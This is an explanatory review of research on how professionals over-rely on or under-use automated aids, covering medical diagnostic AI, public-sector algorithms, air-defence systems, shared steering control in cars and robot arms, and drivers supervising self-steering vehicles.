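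Aids that fail in half of all cases make errors easier to study, but they are unlike the tools a hospital would buy. The aid tested in a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) was far more reliable, and was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists (2.3%). Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting one of its errors in 12 readings, which is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those where the aid was wrong. They also lost accuracy in another 20 readings without adopting one of its errors, so a change from right to wrong after seeing advice doesn't always mean that someone followed bad advice.

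A patient whose slide is one of the 120 faces a real risk that the pathologist will accept the aid's error. A hospital deciding whether to install the aid also has to count the patients it helps, and in this trial diagnoses improved more often than they got worse.

Evidence from ordinary clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. A classification program did about as well as chance at telling those specialists' notes from notes by colleagues without the chatbot. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the test could easily miss a specialist who accepted one wrong assessment in fifty, or who accepted assessments that matched what they would have written anyway.

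### When the advice comes with sources

Many medical chatbots now cite guidelines and textbooks so that doctors can check their answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use those citations. The researchers built a system called CORA, which searches a medical library and answers with links to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

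The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. These 23 negative consultations were about 3% of all decisions, compared with about 7% among the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

The citations were strongly related to who changed their mind. The table covers the decisions in which only one of CORA and the physician was right at first.

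| Physician's judgement of the citations | Accepted CORA's right answer | Gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

These physicians had looked at the evidence, since the study required them to rate every passage before they could go on. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable. In this study, reading the sources sometimes strengthened the error, even though it is the obvious way for a doctor with spare time to check an answer.

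However, the citations may not have caused the physicians to change their minds. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing and then read the passages generously. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the quality of the citations, and the most worrying figure is based on only 23 decisions.

### What experience changes

An experienced doctor is more likely to have a reason to reject wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti discuss similarly concluded that experience reduces over-reliance without preventing it.

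Less experienced people may also have more to gain from an aid, so deferring more often isn't necessarily a worse policy for them. But in the study by Chanda and colleagues, accuracy improved at every level of experience. Twenty of the 46 physicians had practised for at least ten years after their residency, and the group as a whole improved by nearly 12 points.

Confidence can mislead experienced people as well. In a study described in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Ong and colleagues gave clinicians difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. The clinicians were more confident when they had the AI, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. The increase in confidence was unjustified in about a third of cases.

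### Officials and the advice they expect

Experiments in public administration have found less automation bias than those in medicine, though the two fields define it differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm, and others received an equivalent prediction from a human expert. Those who received the algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it. This is evidence against a special trust in algorithms, but both groups may have given the advice too much weight.

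The second experiment found selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. The pattern was similar whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Selective adherence is harder to notice than general deference, because officials could accept unfavourable predictions about minorities and question the same predictions about everyone else while their office's overall rate of agreement with the software looked reasonable.

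Civil servants took part only in the third experiment, and they did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and the researchers suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but officials could also differ from other people, or the earlier finding could have been due to chance. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* describes selective adherence as a general tendency of human decision-makers, but one positive result out of two is not enough to support that claim.

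Officials can defer to a computer for years when their organisation treats its output as settled. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system showed money missing from local branches and led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 of the sub-postmasters who ran them. Software errors were a far more likely explanation than theft by hundreds of sub-postmasters, and there was substantial evidence of such errors, but those in charge believed the system.

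A decision to prosecute does not have to be made in seconds, so haste is a poor explanation, but automation bias may not be the whole explanation either. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who blames a gross failure of management, and managers may defend a system because admitting a fault would have serious consequences. Such deference resembles that of the judges who used risk scores to protect themselves, and giving staff more time would not change their reasons for it.

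### Analysts and missile crews

A little knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of the job, may make people more deferential. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so this pattern may describe new recruits better than trained analysts.

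Organisations can also teach people to defer. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems with similar technology, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both use radar to find and identify incoming aircraft and missiles, and both can either leave the decision to fire to a person or fire automatically unless a person stops them. But the two services have different rules and training.

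Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics later said that training emphasised rote drills over judgement. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved misidentified coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had confirmed the attack on the misidentified target.

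The Navy relied more on its crews. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact on an Aegis ship, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. But in 1988 the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, had reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing.

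The comparison shows that people can make fatal errors by trusting a correct system too little as well as by trusting a faulty one too much. It is weaker evidence that the services' policies caused the accidents, because the incidents were few, happened 15 years apart and involved different threats. Both crews were under severe time pressure, so neither case shows how an intelligence analyst with a week to study a report would behave.

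### Good advice that professionals reject

Doctors in peacetime also override correct advice, and recent trials suggest they do so often. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

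The physicians' answers reflected very little of the model's advantage. They may have rejected good advice or asked questions that did not elicit it. Speed explains little, since the physicians with the model averaged 519 seconds per case and the others 565.

Two later trials found larger benefits, but again did not show that a physician with the AI did better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a second trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about managing patients, and those who used it took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, an AI improved diagnosis both when it gave the first opinion and when it gave the second.

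Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, could identify some of the good advice that physicians left out. They asked 101 American generalists to write patient care plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's opinion. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had rated the benefit or harm of thousands of possible actions, and plans scored higher for including the beneficial ones and leaving out the harmful ones.

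Access to AI raised the physicians' scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. In the transcripts, it recommended many appropriate actions that physicians then left out of their plans. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans, including the bad ones, would have raised their scores above those of the AI's own answers, so the physicians were also contributing something that the AI had missed.

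The scoring may exaggerate this under-reliance. Many of the omitted actions were counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may do without writing them in the plan, and the automated grader often marked an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Wu and colleagues also found that sending more messages did not predict a better score, so longer conversations alone may not fix under-reliance.

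In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their accuracy. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came largely from the same image. The same shadow can mislead both a radiologist and an AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate observations would be.

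The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people can recognise bad advice when they are better at the task, but have trouble recognising good advice when the AI is better.

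### When the aid is much better

AI can now be much more accurate than physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

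With a gap of that size, a physician who reviews the AI's diagnoses can easily do more harm than good. Suppose the physician and the AI make errors independently on 100 of the very hard cases. Only the AI would be right in about 53 of them, and only the physician in about 6. Even a physician who corrected all six of those AI errors would make the results worse by wrongly overruling the AI in more than six of the 53 cases, and one who corrected only three would do so by wrongly overruling it in more than three.

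The physicians in the CORA study faced a smaller gap. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answers were right in 608. They rejected CORA's right answer 61 times when their own was wrong, and kept their own right answer 31 times when CORA was wrong. In six more decisions, they dropped a right answer that CORA had agreed with. Always following CORA would have produced 36 more right answers.

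When only one of the two, CORA or the physician, was right and a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions (84%), so deferring was usually the better choice. When no citation seemed to support its answer, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 such decisions, so the physicians' resistance to unsupported answers lost them more right answers than it saved.

Blaming the physicians would be unfair, since nobody told them how accurate CORA was or whether they had answered correctly. Counting right answers also treats all errors as equally serious. A doctor might reasonably reject an aid's advice more often if wrongly accepting it could kill a patient and wrongly rejecting it would only mean another test.

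Deference is therefore not a fault in itself, and telling professionals to overrule a superior aid more often would do harm. They should still overrule it when they have specific evidence against its advice, however good its record is. For example, a radiologist may know that a patient had surgery and see that the AI has mistaken the scar for a tumour. A vague feeling that the AI is wrong is a much weaker reason to overrule it if the AI is usually right in disagreements.

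The cases an aid gets wrong are often hard for the reviewer too. The physicians' first answers were right in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (52%), compared with 73% of the decisions where CORA was right. A reviewer who always chose correctly between the physician's first answer and CORA's would have been right in 692 of the 736 decisions (94%). Both were wrong in the other 44, and those errors would have remained unless the physician had found new evidence.

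Relying on a good aid may also weaken the skill needed to catch its errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a study of endoscopists who had used AI to help find growths in the bowel. When they later worked without it, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before they started using AI. Changes in patients or workload could account for some of the decline. But if the loss of skill is real, a doctor could be right to follow the aid in each case and still become less able to notice when it fails.

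## Continuous shared control: how reliance differs when the operator acts all the time

When a car helps to steer, the driver and the car both steer throughout the journey, so the driver makes no separate decisions to accept or reject the car's help. A driver who relies on the car too much just steers less. This is harder to see than a radiologist accepting a program's label, which happens at a particular moment and can be counted. Over-reliance might also be rarer under shared control, because someone who is already steering doesn't have to notice a problem from the outside and then step in.

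### Blending two commands

The simplest way to share control is to take a weighted average of two commands. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, use the standard formula for a robot arm that a person guides with a joystick:

u = αm + (1 − α)h

Here m is the machine's command, h is the person's, and u is the command that the arm or vehicle follows. α is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine has full control).

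Suppose a driver steers 2° to the left (−2°) while the machine steers 4° to the right (+4°), and α is 0.5. The car's wheels turn 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = +1°, to the right. If the driver stops steering, h becomes 0 and the wheels turn +2°. If the driver eases off to −1°, they turn +1.5°. Deference in shared control therefore appears as reduced effort, and it can happen gradually, without the driver deciding to trust the machine.

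Overruling the machine also takes effort for as long as the driver's and the machine's steering inputs differ, whereas a radiologist can reject a label with one click, however high the program's confidence score is. To turn the wheels −2° when the machine steers +4°, the driver has to steer −8°, or −26° if α is 0.8.

Designs differ in what happens when the person does nothing. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robot arms that gives the machine full control whenever the person lets go of the joystick. In the steering example, the wheels would then turn +4° instead of +2°. The arm that Collier and colleagues built moves only while the person pushes the joystick. Even that design does not guarantee attention, because the joystick sets the arm's speed and α blends only the direction. When α is 1, a push in any direction sends the arm towards the machine's goal.

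Researchers in stroke rehabilitation have directly measured fading effort, which they call slacking. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011), patients used an arm weakened by a stroke to follow a moving dot on a screen, while a robotic exoskeleton adapted its support to what the arm needed. When they did only this task, the 13 patients in the analysis held up about half of the arm's weight and the robot held up the rest.

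When the patients also had to watch for symbols in the corners of the screen and click a mouse, they held up only about a quarter of the arm's weight. The robot made up the difference in force, but their vertical tracking error still doubled. A beep that repeated faster as the error grew brought their effort and accuracy back close to the original levels even with the second task, so they evidently had the strength to do more.

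Distraction caused this drop in effort, so the experiment does not show that people try less whenever a machine helps them. People using healthy arms showed no significant drop, but the robot gave them almost no support from the start. Reducing effort is also sometimes sensible. A driver on a straight motorway gains little by resisting a system that steers well, whereas a stroke patient needs the exercise.

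### Two forces on one wheel

When a computer blends its commands with a person's before they reach the vehicle, the person may not know how much the computer has changed their input. In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel, so the driver feels its force through the hands. The car's front wheels follow the steering wheel as usual.

A rough model treats the motor and the driver's arms as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards a different angle. If the motor has stiffness Kₘ and the arms have stiffness Kₕ, the wheel settles at

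u = (Kₘm + Kₕh) / (Kₘ + Kₕ)

This is the blending formula with α = Kₘ / (Kₘ + Kₕ). When the driver and motor are equally stiff, α is 0.5 and the wheel settles at +1°, as before. If the driver tenses to three times the motor's stiffness, α falls to 0.25 and the wheel settles at −0.5°. If the driver relaxes almost completely, α approaches 1 and the wheel settles near +4°.

The haptic system in *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) is designed to let drivers change the automation's share of control from moment to moment without pressing a button. The driver overrides the automation by gripping harder and tensing the arm muscles, yields by relaxing them, and can feel what the automation is doing in either case.

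The force on the steering wheel gives drivers information that a decision aid's finished answer does not. If the automation starts to steer towards a parked lorry, the driver feels the wheel pull the wrong way before the car has moved far. But if the automation has failed to detect the lorry and is holding a straight course, the driver gets no such warning. Haptic sharing should therefore help more against errors of commission than errors of omission.

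### Whether sharing avoids the pitfalls of automation

For ten years, three Dutch engineers debated in front of their students whether cars should share control with drivers or trade it. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, set out both sides. They start from six pitfalls of automation:

- People lose track of the situation, or of what the system is currently doing.
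- They lose manual skill.
- Their workload swings between too little and too much.
- They adapt their behaviour in ways that use up the safety gain, for example by driving faster.
- They rely on the automation when they shouldn't.
- They refuse to use it when it would help.

Abbink blames these pitfalls on traded control rather than on automation itself. Under traded control, the car steers alone until something goes wrong, and the driver then has to work out what is happening and take over, often within seconds. Pilots manage this because they have long training, strict procedures and usually more time. A driver who shares control is already steering and has felt through the wheel where the automation does well and badly. Sharing control doesn't require less capable automation, because the same sensors and software can support either arrangement.

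Abbink cites a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the steering automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had left the steering to the automation ran off it.

De Winter replies that such a failure at such a moment is rare, and that sharing control brings little benefit the rest of the time. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane when steering manually and 7.4 cm with haptic help. Automation alone can hold a lane better than people do, so precise steering is not a reason to involve the driver. Sharing control also has drawbacks. The driver and the machine may push against each other when only one of them is steering into another lane, and annoyed drivers may switch the system off. When the forces are faint, drivers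 can't tell whether the system is on.

De Winter's best argument comes from another simulator study, in which the automation swerved to avoid a pedestrian, either alone or through a wheel that the driver was also holding. De Winter uses the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. The estimate is 10 collisions if the automation had sole control, 55 if it shared control and pushed hard on the wheel, and 228 if it pushed gently. The 99% is an assumption, but a person's input can do more harm than good when the machine is much better at the task, as when physicians overrule a better diagnostic AI.

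Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate because shared control, by definition, concerns tasks that either the human or the automation could do alone, and no driver can react as fast as an automatic brake. De Winter objects that this removes a counterexample by redefining the subject. The exclusion is consistent with the definition, but it limits Abbink's argument to ordinary driving and failures of the automation, leaving out the moments when the automation is more capable than the driver.

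Petermeijer concludes that the choice between sharing and trading control depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the driver can get. On a motorway, a system that can give the driver ten seconds' warning before a takeover can safely trade control. In a city, where the automation may reach its limits without notice, drivers need to share control or at least keep their hands near the wheel. Petermeijer also points out that there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally engaged. After a few months with a haptic system, a driver might have both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

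### Obstacles that only one of them can see

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested shared and traded control when both the driver and the automation could miss obstacles. Eleven people drove a simulated military vehicle at a constant 36 km/h along a track with ten obstacles. Each obstacle came into view about four seconds before the vehicle would reach it. On each run, the driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation could not detect another two. The drivers knew this, but not which obstacles would be affected.

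Each driver used three arrangements. In the first, the driver and the automation shared control through the steering wheel. In the second, an autopilot steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In the third, called active safety, the driver steered and the automation took over when it predicted a collision.

| Obstacles hit | Invisible to the driver | Undetected by the automation | Visible to both | All |
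|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Haptic sharing** | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1 of 198 | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |
| **Autopilot** | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 5 of 198 | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| **Active safety** | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 3 of 198 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |

Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that haptic sharing gave the best overall team performance. Drivers who shared control also swerved less widely around the obstacles they avoided. But the number of obstacles hit did not differ statistically significantly overall between the three arrangements. The clearest result was that drivers with active safety hit far more of the obstacles they couldn't see, often because they would not let go of the wheel when the automation steered to avoid an obstacle.

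The obstacles that the automation missed are the best test of over-reliance, and sharing control had no advantage on them. Drivers hit two of these obstacles when sharing control, one with the autopilot and none with active safety, which left the steering to the driver until an emergency. When sharing control, drivers began to swerve an average of 9.7 metres before an obstacle that the automation missed and 12.1 metres before one that it could detect, a delay of about a quarter of a second at the vehicle's speed. The delay was about a third of a second with the autopilot and about a twentieth with active safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that drivers using shared control or the autopilot were waiting for the automation to act.

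Sharing control also caused some new errors. Drivers alone avoided all 264 obstacles that they could see, and the automation alone avoided all 24 that it could detect. Together they hit 9 of the 594 that both could detect. The drivers had much more reason to stay alert than someone whose car makes one serious steering error a year, because they knew that the automation would miss two obstacles in every ten.

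### Robots that follow a shared plan

*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared shared control with switching control in a slower vehicle and found no difference. People wearing virtual-reality headsets guided a simulated robot through a forest with pools of toxic waste. In the switching condition, the robot drove itself until the user took over with a joystick. In the shared condition, the robot always drove itself, but the user could shift its planned path left or right.

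The 20 people who completed the first experiment took an average of 283 seconds with shared control and 287 with switching, and rated the workload at 48.5 and 50.9 out of 100. Eleven preferred switching. In a second experiment, 20 other people also had to spot animals, to test whether shared control would free up their attention. Again, workload, time and exposure to the waste did not differ significantly, and preferences split evenly.

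The experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance, because participants knew the robot could not detect the toxic pools and so had no reason to defer to it about the one hazard that mattered. "Shared control" here meant that the user edited a plan and the robot carried it out, which is closer to reviewing and correcting a proposal than to steering at the same time as the robot. An earlier version by the same group let users push the robot off its course directly, but it returned to its own path when they stopped, and they complained of fighting it.

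Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that equal blending can be a poor way to correct a machine. An AI model controlled their robot arm by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. By itself, the model succeeded only 8.3% of the time on the test tasks, which were unlike those in its training. Fourteen people did the tasks in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm.

| Success rate | Simulation | Real arm |
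|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending (α = 0.5 while the person steers) | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Takeover (α = 0 while the person steers) | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Blending that depends on agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

Takeover is a form of traded control, and it had a higher success rate than equal blending in both settings. Zhou and colleagues tested each method only against the person working alone, so the ranking is uncertain. The weakness of equal blending is that opposing inputs can cancel out. One simulated task required people to push the arm in the opposite direction from the model for some time. If both push at full strength, the result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the arm doesn't move.

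The last method avoids this by changing α with the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

When the commands point in opposite directions, α is about 0.002 and the person has almost full control. When they are at right angles, α is 0.5. When they point the same way, α is about 0.998, so the person's steering has almost no effect, even though the movement goes as they intended. This works well for letting people correct errors, but it gives them little chance to learn how well they would have done alone.

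### Whose skill it was

A decision aid's advice is separate from the user's own judgement. A radiologist, for example, can write down a diagnosis before opening the program's answer, then compare the two. In shared control, the operator sees only the combined result and may think the machine's contribution was their own.

Suppose a learner wants the wheels to turn −2° and steers only −1°, while the machine steers −3° and α is 0.5. The wheels turn exactly −2°, and the learner may conclude that −1° was right. The learner would then turn only half as far as necessary when steering the same bend alone. Other mistakes can be hidden in the same way, and the better the machine corrects them, the less the learner sees of them.

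The study by Collier and colleagues suggests that people notice large differences in help but not small ones. Twenty-four people used the robot arm to grasp objects in pairs of trials, and said which trial had given them more help. When α differed by 0.1 between the trials, most people said the help was equal. When it differed by 0.2 or more, more than half answered correctly, but on average people judged only three of five pairs correctly.

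As α rose, performance improved, with the arm taking more direct paths, but the same people reported a weaker sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions were causing what happened. They agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". This seems to count against the worry that people mistake the machine's skill for their own. But they also reported less agency when the arm's direction differed more from the one they had chosen on the joystick, so people may notice a machine when it contradicts them but still overlook its help. Collier and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which people attributed improvements to themselves even when they knew they had been helped.

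People may also adapt to the help in ways that cancel its benefits. In the simulator study that found slightly better lane-keeping with haptic steering, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with the help and 105.7 km/h without it. De Winter and colleagues report that the designers could prevent this by reducing the steering force above a certain speed. A radiologist can also adapt to a decision aid, by reading more scans in a day, but a driver who speeds up also has less time to correct the next error.

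The other concern is that shared control may impair how operators learn skills. De Winter and colleagues cite research which found that physically guiding people's limbs does not help them learn movements and may hinder them. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* describes an analysis in which patients who slacked more during robot therapy recovered less. This is a correlation, and patients with less capacity to recover may also have made less effort.

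There is less evidence that people lose a skill they already have. De Winter and colleagues found mostly correlational studies and anecdotes, and suggest this may be because a proper test is hard to run, since one group would have to give up the automation for a long time while another kept using it. In a 1958 experiment that involved no automation, people learned to keep a model aeroplane steady and then did not practise for a year or two. They were worse when they returned, but recovered in about 15 minutes. That is fast enough for a driver who goes back to an ordinary car on an empty road, but not for one whose steering assistance fails in a bend.

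### Help designed to teach

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to design shared control that would keep learners safe while still letting them learn. Their method steers people towards situations in which they have the most to learn. It estimates how well a learner would do from a given position with and without help. A large gap between the two estimates means the learner could improve there. If the gap is small, the situation is either too easy or too hard to teach much.

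A learner on a racetrack might take a corner well from the usual line but be unable to recover after drifting wide. Ordinary assistance would keep the car on the usual line. The new method sometimes guides it wide, because it chooses each action by a score that gives equal weight to learning and to performance. It also lowers the machine's share where there is more to learn, according to the formula

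α′ = α(1 − φ)

where φ is the estimated value of the situation for learning, from 0 to 1. If α is 0.8 and φ is 0.75, the machine's share falls to 0.2, and the learner can see much more clearly what their own steering does.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method with 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Thirty drove laps of a racetrack and 30 practised parallel parking. Within each task, a third practised with the new method, a third with ordinary blending in which the machine had an 80% share, and a third alone. To measure improvement, the researchers had everyone drive without help before and after practising.

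On the racetrack, people who practised with the new method improved their unaided lap times by about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary blending. They also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone, but practising alone improved lap times the most. The new method did better than solo practice on the smoothness of the driving and its similarity to an expert's.

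In parking, the new method's benefit was clearest when people had to start from an angle they had not practised, where it produced more than seven times the improvement of ordinary blending. People using the new method also had fewer collisions during practice than those working alone, though those using ordinary blending had the fewest.

Multiples like these can be misleading, because a modest improvement is many times larger than one close to zero. Each group also had only ten people. The experiments lasted about an hour, so they show that ordinary blending can stop people from gaining skill, but not that it makes them lose it. Srivastava and colleagues assumed that learners mistake the machine's corrections for their own skill, but didn't measure what the learners believed. A simpler explanation is that people with a 20% share of the control got little driving practice. An experiment could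 separate these explanations by showing one group exactly how much of each turn was theirs. If that group learned more than people who had the same help without that information, misattribution would be part of the problem.

### Separating role from pace

None of these experiments compares shared control with a decision aid on the same task. They mostly compare it with traded control, so the contrast between a driver who feels the wheel and a radiologist who reads a label depends partly on reasoning about how the two systems work. That reasoning gives good reason to think people defer differently when they share control, because they have no finished answer to accept, can give way gradually, and get constant physical signals about what the machine is doing. The evidence that they rely on the machine less is much weaker.

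Car owners' survey answers point in that direction. Some cars keep their steering assistance on while the driver makes small adjustments, and others switch it off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reports in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that owners of the first kind of car were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would drive hands-free when conditions were unnerving. But these are drivers' own predictions, and people who like to steer may choose different cars from people who don't.

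Pace is the harder problem because role and pace would change together if designers followed Petermeijer's advice to trade control when there is plenty of warning and share it when there is little. Comparing an unhurried radiologist with a driver in traffic then couldn't show which of the two matters. The experiments that gave people more or less time with a decision aid kept their role the same, whereas a few driving experiments varied the role at a fixed pace. In one of these, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people shared or traded the steering with the same automation at a fixed 50 km/h. None of these experiments varied role and pace independently, and de Winter and colleagues knew of only a few studies that had directly compared sharing and trading.

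Shared control can also be slow. Collier and colleagues' robot arm moved at no more than 10 centimetres a second, and only while the user pushed the joystick. In the part of the study where people could set α with a dial, the researchers told them that it didn't matter how long they took. This is a clearer case of unhurried sharing than a writer and an AI agent working on the same document, because the user and the machine both shaped every movement. People could easily change how much they relied on the machine, but they made a noticeable change in only about 16% of trials. The dial started at 0.5, and in just over half of the trials the average setting stayed close to that.

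The arm always headed for the right object, so the study could not show whether people would have caught an error. A version in which the arm sometimes reached for the wrong object could test the effects of role and available time together. Half of the participants would steer along with the arm, and the other half would approve or reject each movement before it began. Within each half, some would have as long as they liked and others only a few seconds. If people who steered caught more errors even with unlimited time, the role itself would matter. If the two roles differed only when people had to hurry, sharing control would help mainly under time pressure and would offer little to a radiologist who has plenty of time to check.

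## Cases in between: supervising a self-steering car and approving the work of AI agents

A driver whose car steers itself may have almost nothing to do for an hour and then, without warning, have two seconds to avoid a crash. A programmer working with an AI agent can take as long as they like over any one request for approval, but may get a hundred requests in a day, too many to check them all that slowly. Both review a machine's work, as a radiologist does, but neither has a single pace, so neither fits neatly into the table of role and pace.

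### Watching a car that steers itself

Most driving automation on sale is what the industry calls Level 2. The car controls its speed and steering, while the driver must watch the road continuously and remains responsible for the driving. For most of the journey drivers only watch, although they may keep their hands on the wheel, which makes it look as if they share control.

People in this position are prone to the out-of-the-loop performance problem, which is difficulty taking over from failed automation after a period without direct control. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people whose navigation task was automated by an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with poor situation awareness, a weak grasp of what was happening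 and what it meant. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept.

Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes, including lapses of vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people receive, but found most support for a shift from active to passive processing. People watching a program plan a route can follow along without working out where they are, which they would have to do if they planned it themselves.

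The harm they measured was a delay, which matters much more to a driver approaching a stationary car than to a radiologist, who can usually take an extra minute to get back into a case.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) defines the out-of-the-loop problem broadly enough to include anyone who accepts or rejects a computer's actions. That definition covers the radiologist too, but the scan stays on the screen, so the radiologist can start again from the evidence. In a moving system, the automation can also hide the evidence. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, which kept the pilot from noticing the failure until the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet.

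If passive processing is the main cause, making drivers look at the road may not be enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, and then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

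Victor and colleagues, who all worked for Volvo Cars, concluded that these drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. The students who misread a gauge in the life-support experiment made a similar error, but more time would probably have helped the drivers more. A driver who expects the car to brake finds out within seconds that it isn't braking, whereas nothing on the students' screens would have corrected their misreading. The 28% figure combines results for the car and the bag, and some drivers may have judged that the bag was safe to hit.

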